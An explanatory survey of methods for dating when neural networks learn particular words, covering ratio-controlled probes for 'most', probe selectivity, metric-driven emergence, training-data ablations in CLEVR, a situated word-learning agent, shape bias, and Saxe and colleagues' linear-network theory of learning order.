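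Two experiments on "most" controlled difficulty from the start by varying the ratio between two groups of objects. Their design came from research on people. Adults who see many dots for a fifth of a second can't count them but can estimate which colour is more numerous. Their accuracy depends mainly on the ratio, a regularity called Weber's law, so 6 against 12 is as easy as 12 against 24.

Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, trained a network called FiLM to judge whether a caption is true of a picture of coloured shapes. They tested it on new pictures with captions such as "More than half the shapes are red shapes". Each picture contained only two kinds of object, in a ratio between 1:2 and 7:8. The objects were scattered at random, placed in pairs, or separated with each kind on its own side. In half of the tests, they adjusted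 the sizes so that the larger group did not also cover more of the picture. A network trained on captions with many different quantifiers had the following accuracies on those tests.

| Arrangement | 1:2 | 2:3 | 3:4 | 4:5 | 5:6 | 6:7 | 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 100% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| In pairs | 99% | 99% | 96% | 91% | 87% | 84% | 80% |
| On separate sides | 99% | 98% | 92% | 88% | 82% | 78% | 72% |

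By a 75% criterion, the finished network had learned "more than half" for every ratio when the objects were scattered, and for every ratio except 7:8 when they were on separate sides. By a 90% criterion, it had learned the phrase only up to 5:6 when the objects were scattered and up to 3:4 when they were on separate sides.

Nearly balanced groups were also uncommon in the training pictures, so their rarity could explain the drop in accuracy, as with the ties in CLEVR. Kuhnle and Copestake argue that rarity is not the only cause, because accuracy fell gradually and rarity alone should have made it fall suddenly. Accuracy also fell no further in this network than in a second one that they trained only on captions with "half", even though this network had far fewer of those captions to learn from.

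O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2019), in *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of 'Most'*, used pictures of blue and yellow dots in ratios from 1:2 to 9:10 and in four arrangements. "Most of the dots are blue" was true equally often for every combination of ratio and arrangement, so a preference for one answer could not make one combination look harder than another. They tested two kinds of network, one that processes the whole picture at once and one that takes a series of glimpses. In both, accuracy fell as the ratio became more even, and the absolute difference had no significant effect once they controlled for ratio. This suggests that ratio would also have been a better measure of difficulty for "more" and "fewer" in CLEVR, where 1 against 2 and 4 against 5 counted as equally hard because both differ by one.

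They summarised each network's accuracy with a formula from research on people. If n₁ is the larger number and n₂ the smaller,

accuracy = 1 − ½ · erfc( (n₁ − n₂) / (w · √2 · √(n₁² + n₂²)) ).

Here erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the groups become easier to tell apart, and w measures how imprecise the network's sense of number is. For scattered dots, the shallowest of the whole-picture networks had a w of 0.363, which corresponds to about 89% correct for 2:1 and 58% for 10:9. (Kuhnle and Copestake also report a "Weber fraction", but theirs is the ratio at which accuracy is 75%, so the numbers are not comparable.)

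Neither study reports a separate date for each ratio. Kuhnle and Copestake graded only the finished networks, and the learning curves in the other study combine all the ratios. But a researcher could get a date for every ratio by fitting w at each checkpoint, provided that the formula fits throughout training as well as it does at the end. By the formula, a network reaches 75% on 2:1 when w has fallen to about 0.66, on 4:3 at about 0.30, and on 10:9 at about 0.11.

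The second study also had ceiling effects. Its deepest whole-picture network made too few errors for a reliable statistical estimate, as did all of its whole-picture networks on dots in columns, so the researchers left those results out of the analysis.

### Why a trained probe can date a word too early

A trained probe adds another difficulty because its classifier may learn the task even if the model hasn't. Gjinika, Arici and colleagues, in *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, fitted classifiers to checkpoints of Pythia, a family of text-only models. One classifier judged whether sentences with "and" were well formed. On the model with 160 million parameters, it was already 95.25% accurate after 512 training steps, or about 1 billion of nearly 300 billion training tokens. By almost any accuracy criterion, the model would count as having learned the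 construction by then.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check how much a probe relies on memorisation. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained a probe to predict these labels from a model's activations. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

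A simple linear classifier reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones. A classifier with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two are about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising. Its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is low, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity leaves open whether a probe has used the property of interest or something irrelevant.

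Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that the first layer of their model gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, but the second was more selective, probably because individual words are harder to identify from it. Two checkpoints could differ in the same way, so a researcher should run the control task on each one, not just on the finished model.

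Control tasks can give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored as the least selective of those compared, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the model's activations may also contribute.

Another remedy is to measure how hard it is for the classifier to learn the labels from the activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) train the classifier on a thousandth of the data, use it to predict the next portion, train it again on everything so far, and continue until the data run out. The total prediction error, in bits, is the codelength. If the activations have a clear structure, the classifier can learn it from a few examples and the codelength stays small. In the lowest layer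 of their model, a classifier was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the codelength was 302 kilobits for the random labels and only 173 for the real ones.

Dates from codelength can be later than dates from accuracy. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that scores for parts of speech had levelled off by about step 10,000, while the codelength kept shrinking. Gjinika and colleagues report codelength as compression, which is the number of bits needed to list the labels outright divided by the codelength, so a value of 1 means that the activations didn't help. At step 512, compression was 3.77, which they consider low. At the end of training it ranged from 2.1 to 10 across the model's layers, although every layer was about 97.5% accurate. The early value shows that an accuracy of 95% was a poor basis for a date, but it doesn't show that the model had learned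 nothing by step 512, because it falls within the final range.

The random labels need some adjustment for a grounded model, because "behind" is a single word and there is no vocabulary to relabel. A researcher could instead give each pair of descriptions, such as "red cube" and "metal sphere", a fixed random answer that ignores the picture. A classifier that learns those answers well has enough capacity to memorise pairs. Shuffling the labels is simpler. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled them ten times for each of three seeds, and on one task its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%.

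### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring methods produce many of the sudden jumps in ability that seem to appear above a certain model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. Scoring may also explain why some learning curves stay flat for a long time and then shoot up, in which case the jump may not be a reliable date for the learning.

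*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which an underlying score grows steadily but the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold, so the result jumps from 0 to 1. Accuracy on a single question works this way. If the probability of the right answer to a yes-or-no question rises from 0.40 to 0.60 over ten epochs, a model that always gives its more probable answer is wrong until the probability passes 0.50 and right from then on. When all the questions in a probe are about equally hard, they change from wrong to right at about the same time, and accuracy on the whole probe jumps. When the probe mixes easy and hard questions, the same learning looks gradual.

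The results for "not" in OLMo 2 fit this account well, because the negation usually shifted the model's preference in the right direction but often too little to change its answer.

Several studies have found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability of the right choice and the Brier score, a squared error over the predicted probabilities. On both measures, the models began to improve only after their training loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and French-English translation among the tasks where discontinuities remain. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous breaks in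 several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs with different seeds still formed separate clusters under a continuous measure.

So the metric explains some jumps but not others, and the exam results may have another cause as well. MMLU questions usually require the letter of an answer, and a model that has learned the answer but not how to match answers with letters will score at chance on any metric. The tipping point could therefore partly reflect when the model learned the format. Qian and colleagues found that smaller models give a clearer signal when the test measures the probability of the full answer text, without listing the options, and that lettered options become more competitive for larger models.

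To date a word, a researcher can record the probability the model gives the right answer as well as the answer it chooses. If both probability and accuracy jump between the same two checkpoints, scoring alone can't explain the jump. If the probability rises for several epochs before accuracy changes, the accuracy date marks only when the right answer became more probable than the wrong one.

### Building a probe that can date a word

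A model learns much of what it knows about common words early in training, when many tests are still too hard for it to score above the minimum. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025), which describes a contest to design better early tests, reports that existing benchmarks barely distinguish small text-only models during the first 200 billion tokens.

Qian and colleagues studied the same stage in 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, using 80 tasks in four languages. They judged each way of testing by whether scores rose with training, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Giving the model five solved examples and varying the wording of the question helped throughout. Two reasonable ways of testing ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders.

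Their first standard needs care when dating a word because it favours tests on which models only improve. It would count against the CLEVR probe for "or", where the interesting result was that scores fell. It is safer to use the standard to find items with scores at the floor or ceiling than to discard every learning curve in which scores fall.

For a grounded model, these results suggest the following procedure.

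1. Try the probe on one early and one late checkpoint from a run that will not count towards the results. If a level of difficulty is at chance in both, it needs easier scenes. If it is near 100% in both, it needs harder ones, or an earlier checkpoint.
2. Grade the items by what the word depends on, such as depth for "behind" and ratio for "more". Ties need a level of their own. Within every other level, "yes" and "no" should be equally common, and each level needs enough items. At 75% correct, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 100 independent items and 1.4 with the 1,024 that Kuhnle and Copestake used.
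3. Count how often each level occurs in the training data, and in what kinds of question. Portelance and colleagues did this only after their first explanation had failed.
4. Plot a separate curve for each level, with the two answers apart and the probability of the right answer alongside, and give each level its own date. "Not reached by epoch 25" is a result, and so is "already passed at the first checkpoint".
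5. Include controls at every checkpoint. For a behavioural probe, ask the same questions with the wrong pictures, scored against the answers for the right ones, which shows how much a model can get from the wording alone. For a trained probe, use random labels and also the untrained model at step 0.

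## Experiments that change what the model is taught

A learning curve can show when a model learns a word, but not why it learns the word at that point. A model may learn "and" before "or" because the training data contains more examples of "and", because "and" has an easier meaning, or because the questions that contain "and" look more like the probe. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the training data, training new models, and comparing the curves. According to *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026), a growing body of research manipulates the training data of language models, but computational work on function words is still limited.

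Changing only one thing is hard, though, because words in CLEVR come in whole questions. Removing a word means removing the questions that contain it, along with everything else the model would have learned from them.

### Removing "and" or "or"

Portelance and colleagues used this method to follow up a strange result. Models trained on all of CLEVR had got worse at "yes" questions containing "and" or "or", and had increasingly read "or" as exclusive. They suspected that each word was affecting how the models interpreted the other. In their second experiment, they removed every question containing "and" from the training data, trained five new models for 25 epochs, and tested them on "or". They also trained five models without "or" and tested them on "and".

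Models trained without "and" no longer had trouble with questions whose correct answer was "yes". They settled on inclusive answers to about 70% of the ambiguous "or" questions, which ask about things that meet both conditions, and four of the five runs favoured the inclusive reading. Models trained without "or" learned to use "and" correctly whether the right answer was "yes" or "no".

Removing "and" took away 81,506 questions, or about 12% of the training data. These included every question about whether there is an "equal number" or the "same number" of two things, because all of CLEVR's templates for those questions contain "and". They also included many of the questions about whether two objects share a colour, size, shape or material. The models without "and" were therefore trained on fewer comparisons, and any of these changes could have affected how they handled "or".

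Removing the "or" questions is a cleaner test. The word occurs only in counting questions, so every yes-or-no question stayed in the training data, and the improvement on "and" can't come from a different balance of "yes" and "no" answers. The "or" questions very probably cause the model's trouble with "and".

It is less clear how one word hinders the learning of the other. Portelance and colleagues think that the models take the alternative word into account. But both words join two descriptions, and the network processes them with the same weights, so training on one word may simply disturb weights that the other depends on. Removing one word from training should help the model learn the other under either explanation, so this experiment can't distinguish them.

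In the third experiment, the researchers kept all the questions with "and" but cut those with "or" to 8,610, which matches the proportions in speech to children. The table compares the results for all four sets of training data.

| Training data | Uses of "and" | Uses of "or" | Results for "and" | Results for "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 81,506 | 63,214 | trouble with "yes" questions | trouble with "yes" questions; mostly exclusive in 3 of 5 runs |
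| Without "and" | 0 | 63,214 | – | no such trouble; mostly inclusive in 4 of 5 runs |
| Without "or" | 81,506 | 0 | no such trouble | – |
| Proportions from speech to children | 81,506 | 8,610 | trouble with "yes" questions | no such trouble; mostly inclusive in 5 of 5 runs |

The last row has as many uses of "and" as the first, yet "or" stayed inclusive in every run. So the presence of "and" isn't enough to make a model read "or" as exclusive. Across the four rows, models had trouble with a word only when it was common and the other word was also present. Neither explanation predicts this on its own. Portelance and colleagues acknowledge that if the models were considering alternatives, the much more common "and" should have affected "or" more, not less.

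They suggest that the models may have been less uncertain when one word was far more common than the other. Alternatively, the cut may have left a narrower set of "or" questions that happened to look more like the probe. Cutting every "or" template by the same percentage could test the second possibility. Each condition had five runs, and the results differed widely between runs, so the pattern in the table is mainly a reason for further experiments.

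### Does frequency decide the order?

The third experiment was mainly meant to test whether children learn some function words first because they hear them more often. Portelance and colleagues counted the six words in English transcripts from CHILDES, an archive of recorded talk with children. They excluded the children's own speech, leaving about 16 million words addressed to children between nine months and five years old. Then they removed CLEVR questions until the proportions of the two words in each pair roughly matched those in the transcripts.

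| Pair, commoner word first | Split in speech to children | Split in reduced CLEVR | Commoner word, uses left in CLEVR | Rarer word, uses left in CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" / "or" | 90.45% to 9.55% | 90.45% to 9.55% | 81,506 | 8,610 |
| "behind" / "in front of" | 79.62% to 20.38% | 74.36% to 25.64% | 113,881 | 39,260 |
| "more" / "fewer" | 99.1% to 0.9% | 99.1% to 0.9% | 11,570 | 105 |

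The split for speech counts "less" and "fewer" together. The match for "behind" and "in front of" is only approximate because the target words often occur in the same questions, so removing one changes the count of another.

Scores for "behind" stayed about the same as with the full data, but the average score for "in front of" fell to around chance, and its scores varied much more between runs. The models also no longer judged "in front of" better when the objects were far apart. That suggests the models had not learned even a rough version of the relation, at least not one they could use in the probe.

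This is good evidence that unequal frequency can create an order of learning. The models learned the two words together when both were equally common, and CLEVR defines them as mirror images, so neither definition is harder than the other. Reducing the examples of "in front of" was enough to make the models learn "behind" first, as children do.

The result for "fewer" is hard to explain by frequency alone. Only 105 training questions contained the word, about one for every 374 uses of "in front of". The models still answered most of the "fewer" questions correctly when the two groups differed in size, and did better as the difference grew. They scored lower than with the full data, so losing examples had some effect. But if the number of examples alone decided when a model learns a word, the models should have failed on "fewer" long before "in front of".

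Portelance and colleagues point to the kinds of questions in which the words occur. "Fewer" always occurs in yes-or-no questions, whereas questions with "in front of" can have many kinds of answer. The number of yes-or-no questions alone can't be the explanation, because 38% of the uses of "in front of" in the full data are in such questions. If that share stayed the same after the cut, about 15,000 of those uses would remain.

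A better explanation may be how closely the training questions resemble the probe. CLEVR includes questions such as "Are there fewer cubes than spheres?", and the probe uses "Are there fewer of the cubes than the spheres?" A model that can answer the first needs to learn very little to answer the second, particularly after training on more than 11,000 questions of the same form with "more". In the training questions, "in front of" usually occurs inside a description, such as "the thing in front of the cube", where it helps the model find an object. The probe tests whether the relation holds between two objects that the question already identifies.

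This difference can't explain everything either, since "behind" has the same disadvantage and its score didn't fall. But the cut may have made the disadvantage worse for "in front of". The counts of "and" and "more" are the same as in the full data, so the researchers must have removed only questions without those words. That makes the remaining uses of "in front of" more likely to come from long questions, such as those about things both behind one object and in front of another. Accuracy on ordinary CLEVR questions would show whether the models had failed to learn "in front of" or had learned it in a form that didn't carry over to the probe, but Portelance and colleagues report it only for the first experiment.

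The results for "or" fit the frequency explanation worst. The number of training questions containing "or" fell by 86%, but the models did no worse on the word overall. They no longer had more trouble when the answer was "yes" than when it was "no", and they ended up handling "or" better than "and", which was more than nine times as common.

Portelance and colleagues conclude that frequency affects the difficulty of words more than conceptual differences do, though they allow that other factors influence "and" and "or". Their claim about frequency is too strong, because frequency had a large effect on one pair and a small effect on another, and for the third pair the rarer word did better. Comparisons between pairs also depend on the templates. The experiment does weaken the argument that the order in which children learn these words must come from a difference between the concepts, because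 it produced the same order for "behind" and "in front of" without such a difference.

The experiment can't show that frequency causes the order in which children learn these words. In the transcripts, "in front of" occurs 756 times and accounts for about 47 of every million words. In the reduced CLEVR data, where it is meant to be rare, it accounts for about 4,070 of every million. Children hear "in front of" far less often than that, but they learn it with help from gestures, conversation and moving around, none of which CLEVR provides.

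The reduced training set also complicates comparing dates, because it has 545,681 questions instead of 699,989, so each epoch contains 22% fewer training steps. The end of epoch 10 in this experiment corresponds to about epoch 7.8 in the first one. A word that reaches the criterion at epoch 8 with the full data and at epoch 10 with the reduced data has taken about the same amount of training in both.

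### An agent that learns by bumping into things

In a simulated world, a researcher can control how often each word appears from the start. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network that controls an agent in a three-dimensional room. In each episode, the agent receives a one-word instruction, such as "pencil", and faces two rotating objects. It sees the room from its own position and chooses among eight movements, including turning left and stepping forward. Bumping into the right object gives a reward of +10, bumping into the wrong one gives −10, and running out of time gives 0.

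The 56 words covered 40 shapes, ten colours, two patterns, two relative shades ("darker" and "lighter") and two directions. Everything irrelevant to the instruction varied, so "pencil" could refer to a pencil of any colour. All the words were equally common, so frequency can't explain why the agent learned some before others.

This agent had more to learn than the CLEVR models, which received visual features from a network already trained on photographs. All its weights started at random values. Before it could earn rewards reliably, it had to learn to tell objects from walls and to carry out a sequence of about 60 movements.

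The agent learned words slowly at first, then much faster. Hill and colleagues compare this to the "vocabulary spurt", the rapid growth in many children's vocabularies during their second year. They suggest that some of the initial delay comes from learning to see and move, and that the agent may also learn new words more easily once it knows others.

To separate these causes, they trained one agent on two words and another on 20, and then taught both the larger vocabulary. Both agents could already see and move, but the one that knew 20 words learned new ones faster. Learning to move around the room therefore can't be the whole explanation.

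The source of the second agent's advantage is less certain. It could be better vision instead of knowing words, because an agent that has learned 20 words has also had reason to distinguish many more kinds of objects, and may have trained for longer. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same objects and the same number of training episodes, but reward one of them for only two words.

The learning curves also show how quickly the agent can learn under favourable settings. For each condition, Hill and colleagues trained 16 copies with different training settings, such as the learning rate, and plotted the average of the best five. A copy chosen at random would probably take longer. For example, if the 16 copies reached a given vocabulary at evenly spaced times between 100,000 and 400,000 episodes, the best five would average 140,000 episodes, while all 16 would average 250,000.

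### What a vocabulary spurt can show

A vocabulary spurt may need no special cause. *Defusing the childhood vocabulary explosion* (McMurray, 2007) simulated a learner that gains one point towards every word at each time step and learns a word when that word has enough points. The 10,000 words needed different numbers of points, most of them around 4,000. The learner's vocabulary grew slowly and then accelerated, although the learner gained points at a constant rate.

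Vocabulary growth accelerates because few words are very easy. Suppose the points required to learn each word follow a bell curve with a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. The learner acquires about 214 words between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 1,359 in the next thousand steps, and 3,413 in the thousand after that. McMurray found that growth accelerated even when each new word made the remaining ones harder to learn.

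The same could be true of the simulated agent, since colours and shapes probably differ in difficulty even when they are equally common. The comparison between 2 and 20 known words is better evidence that earlier learning helps, but it doesn't show that earlier learning causes the spurt. Mitchell and McMurray (2009), in *On Leveraged Learning in Lexical Acquisition and Its Relationship to Acceleration*, modelled learners for whom known words make new ones easier. This effect changed the shape and timing of the acceleration, but it couldn't produce acceleration in a model that otherwise had none.

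A stronger kind of acceleration would be for each new example to teach the learner more than earlier examples did. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, looked for this in vocabulary reports on 1,841 children learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, a child's ability θ at age t is

θ = ξ + κ · log(t / a₀) + log H,

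where ξ is the child's basic efficiency, a₀ is a reference age and H is a constant for waking hours. The odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to t^κ. If κ is 1, every hour of experience contributes equally, as in McMurray's simulation. If κ is greater than 1, later hours contribute more.

The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With a κ of 1, the odds that a child says a given word would rise by a third between 18 and 24 months. With a κ of 10.6, they rise about 21-fold. For language models trained on up to 24 million words of talk with children, the comparable value was around 1 for most words.

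Those models learned only from text, so the result leaves open whether grounded models can accelerate in this sense. They might, since the agent that knew 20 words needed less training for each new word. To find out, a researcher would have to count how many times the agent meets each word before learning it, not just plot its vocabulary size. Frank's own evidence also comes from fitting statistical models to observations, without changing what children hear. He mentions better memory, faster processing and more skilful inference as possible reasons why children speed up.

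### Teaching a few words first

Hill and colleagues also used curriculum learning to change the order in which the agent encountered words. One agent trained on all 40 shape words from the beginning. Another started with 2 words and moved on to 5, 10 and finally 40. It advanced when its average reward reached 9.8 out of 10 over 1,000 consecutive trials (about 99% correct choices if it never ran out of time). The agent with the curriculum learned all 40 words sooner.

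The training order does cause this effect, but it changes several things at once. In 1,000 episodes, each word comes up about 25 times if there are 40 equally common words, but about 500 times if there are only two. The agent can learn to see, walk and choose while training on those two words, and it already has these skills when the other 38 are introduced. The curriculum may therefore have helped with movement and vision more than with words.

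Introducing words at different points in training also makes their dates harder to compare. A word that the agent first encounters after 200,000 episodes can't have an earlier date than that, even if the agent learns it from ten examples. For such a word, the number of episodes since its introduction, or the number of times the agent has encountered it, is more informative than the total amount of training. The same applies to rare words in CLEVR, where a model may take many epochs to learn a word but need few examples of it.

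In other work, a curriculum has not always helped. Frank cites experiments in which ordering text by the age of the child it was addressed to, or by other measures of simplicity, did not improve language models. *Exploring Curriculum Learning for Vision-Language Tasks* (2024) reports that a curriculum helped models trained on limited data on tests with pictures and text, especially when the models had first trained on text alone. On text-only tests, the curriculum seemed to help mainly the smaller models. Hill's agent may have had more to gain from a curriculum than most models, because its only feedback was a single reward at the end of an episode.

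Hill and colleagues also sped up the early stages of word learning by giving the agent an extra task. They saved the last four views from each episode and trained the agent to predict from these views and the instruction whether the reward had been positive, negative or zero. The words and objects were the same, so when a model learns a word depends on how much it extracts from each example as well as on the examples themselves.

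### Shape or colour?

A model's earlier learning can also affect how it interprets a new word. Young children who hear a new name for an object tend to apply it to other things of the same shape more often than to things of the same colour. This tendency, called the shape bias, rules out many possible meanings and may help children learn nouns.

Hill and colleagues used made-up words to test whether an agent had a shape bias or a colour bias. During training, "dax" might always refer to a black pencil, and the agent saw no other pencils and no other black objects. At intervals, they paused training and asked the agent for a "dax", giving it a choice between a blue pencil and a black fork. Choosing the pencil indicated a shape bias, and choosing the fork a colour bias.

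An agent developed a colour bias after learning eight colour words and no shape words, and so did one that had learned eight of each. A notable shape bias appeared only when the agent trained on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour has an advantage because it is directly available in the pixels, while the network has to compute shape from many pixels.

The three conditions differ in both the number and the kind of words, so they can't show how much shape training is necessary. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, varied the amount more systematically. They trained image networks to name objects by shape and tested them on objects with new shapes, colours and textures. They counted a network as having a substantial shape bias if it picked the object of the same shape at least 70% of the time. Forty-eight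 pictures were enough, whether they showed six examples of each of eight shapes or 12 examples of each of four. Networks that learned to name objects by colour developed a colour bias from three examples of each of two colours.

Their networks didn't have to move or follow instructions, so this result supports the idea that colour is easier to pick up from pixels. The researchers also tested untrained networks, and found that one already had a shape bias in an early design that drew texture into the coloured picture. They moved texture to a separate input channel to remove this bias. Without that check, they could have attributed to training a bias that came from how they made the pictures.

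It is harder to establish whether the bias then speeds up word learning. Feinman and Lake trained 20 more networks to name shapes, colours and textures together, and followed them for 30 epochs. Networks whose shape bias grew more also learned more shape names, with a correlation of 0.76. An earlier study of eight children found a similar correlation of 0.81. But a network that happens to train well will probably improve on both measures, even if neither affects the other. As a better test, Feinman and Lake propose giving networks a shape bias first and then seeing whether they learn more efficiently.

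Factorial designs can help separate the effects of causes that change together. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes image-recognition models whose training pictures imitated the development of human sight. The researchers changed sharpness, contrast and colour, and trained models with all seven combinations of one, two or three of these changes. The contrast change alone produced as much shape bias as all three together. These models didn't learn language, but the same design could separate the effect of the number of "in front of" questions from the effect of their type.

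### Starting some words from pictures

Researchers can also change what a model knows at the start without changing the training text. Bylinina (2026) did this in *Augustinian BabyLM*, using text-only models trained on about ten million words for ten epochs. The title refers to St Augustine's account of learning words as a child by watching his elders name and point at things.

Each entry in a model's vocabulary normally starts as a random list of numbers, called a vector. Bylinina collected 563,000 labelled regions of pictures and ran them through a vision model trained without text. For a word such as "banana", she averaged the outputs for all the regions with that label and used the average as the word's starting vector. Words without pictures kept their random vectors. All the models then trained on the same text, so the pictures were used only before training began.

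She tested them on pairs of sentences such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", checking which sentence each model gave a higher probability. Before training, the models scored between 49% and 51%, so the test didn't favour either answer. In each of three runs, the model with picture-based vectors was ahead by the time it had processed a million words, and it led by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points at the end of training. This gain in accuracy doesn't translate directly into earlier dates. In one run, the final scores for colour, material, size and shape were all below 65%, so by a 75% criterion neither model had learned any of the four.

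Because the two sets of models differed only in their starting vectors, the vectors very probably caused the improvement. Pairs in which both nouns had picture-based vectors gained about 3 percentage points, while the others gained about 1, but this difference may arise because nouns with pictures are more common, rather than because they have pictures of their own. Among the most frequent nouns, 726 pairs had pictures for both nouns and only three did not. When Bylinina reweighted the two groups to have similar frequencies, their gains were almost the same, at 1.2 and 1.0 points.

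Word splitting added to the problem by giving the comparison group some of the treatment. A model may store a rare word as several pieces, and 76% of the nouns in that group, which had no pictures of their own, contained pieces that had received picture-based vectors from other words.

Bylinina tried to separate the effect of pictures from that of word frequency by making pictures for rarer words. She had a language model write scenes containing words that had no pictures, generated images of the scenes, and used a detector to find the objects. This gave 1,155 more words a visual starting point. If pictures of a word improve knowledge of that word, these words should have gained while the others stayed the same, but the newly pictured words showed no clear gain.

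The result is weak evidence about whether pictures matter, because the new starting vectors were very similar to one another. Their average similarity was 0.71 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.002 for the vectors from real pictures. They seem to have captured the style of the image generator instead of the differences between the objects, so they could give the model little information about any particular object.

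Function words got picture-based vectors as well, because words like "the" and "three" occur in the labels. The models with these vectors predicted hidden function words better in all three runs, but they did no better on grammar tests. A researcher using only those tests would have concluded that pictures make no difference to function words.

Random assignment would deal with the confound more directly. A researcher could pair words of similar frequency that the model stores as single pieces, randomly choose one word from each pair to start from pictures, and swap the two words in another run. The same approach would work in CLEVR. "Behind" would be the rare word in half of the runs and "in front of" in the other half, with the mix of question types held constant. If the model learned each word later whenever it was the rare one, frequency would be the cause of the delay in those models.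 If it learned "in front of" later even when that was the common word, something else about the word or its questions would have to explain the delay.

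## A mathematical account of why some distinctions are learned first

Experiments with altered training data show that a word's frequency and the questions around it can affect when a model learns it, but they give no rule for how large the effect will be. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived a formula for when learning happens in one very simple kind of network. They calculated the whole course of learning from the statistics of the training data and the size of the starting weights.

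### Four items and their properties

The network learns which properties belong to which items. The smallest example has four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another (they can move), the two plants share a third (they have roots), and each item has one of its own, such as flying for the canary or petals for the rose. A name can also serve as a property, in which case "animal" would behave like moving and "canary" like flying.

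The input has one unit per item, so the network doesn't have to recognise a canary in a picture. The network outputs a number for each property, ideally 1 if the item has the property and 0 if it doesn't. It has a hidden layer between input and output, and it is linear because each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. A single layer of weights could represent everything this network can, but the hidden layer changes how the network learns.

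With a small learning rate, the change in the weights over an epoch depends on averages over the data, chiefly a table of how strongly each item goes with each property. Saxe and colleagues use singular value decomposition to write this table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern contrasts some items with others and links the contrast to certain properties. For example, one pattern separates the canary and the salmon, which can move, from the oak and the rose, which have roots. Each pattern has a strength, s, which measures how much of the table it accounts for.

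### The learning curve of one pattern

If the starting weights are small, the network learns each pattern almost independently of the others. Let a be how strongly the network currently expresses a pattern. It starts at a small value a₀ and changes according to

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ.

The factor a makes the start slow. The error has to pass through one layer of weights to correct the other, so while both layers are weak, neither changes much. The factor s − a slows learning again at the end, when little error remains. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

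a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Time t is in epochs, and τ is 1/(Pλ), where P is the number of training examples and λ the learning rate. To date the pattern, one can ask when a reaches half its final value, much as Chang and Bergen did for words. Setting a = s/2 gives e^(2st/τ) = s/a₀ − 1, and therefore

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

The last column below assumes that τ is 20 epochs.

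| Strength s | Starting value a₀ | Half-way time | In epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.9τ | 38 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.5τ | 69 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 4.6τ | 92 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 4.2τ | 84 |

Doubling the strength of a pattern nearly halves the time the network needs to learn it. This requires a hidden layer. Without one, every pattern that starts near zero is half learned at about 0.69τ, whatever its strength.

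Learning also happens in steps. A pattern of strength 1 takes 2.2τ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value, however small its starting value a₀. A smaller starting value lengthens only the wait before the rise, from about 2.4τ at a₀ = 0.001 to about 3.5τ at a₀ = 0.0001. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same behaviour for a sequence of patterns, where the wait before each one grows with the logarithm of the inverse starting scale.

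The third and fourth rows show that starting weights can reverse the order. The pattern of strength 0.8 reaches half strength before the pattern of strength 1 because it starts ten times larger. Two runs on identical data with different random seeds can therefore give different dates, and sometimes different orders. The starting value matters more for weaker patterns. Making it ten times smaller delays a pattern of strength 2 by about 0.6τ and one of strength 1 by about 1.2τ.

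### Plants and animals before canaries and salmon

The formula gives half-way times for the four patterns in the small example. The patterns' strengths are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1. If the two weakest have a strength of 1 and every pattern starts at 0.001, the times are as follows.

| Pattern | Strength | Half-way time |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | 2.65 | 1.5τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2τ |
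| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.5τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.5τ |

The split between animals and plants is stronger because it involves all four items and more of their properties. If "learned" means an output of at least 0.75 for the right name, the network learns "animal" at about 2.2τ and "canary" at about 3.5τ, although it sees every item equally often.

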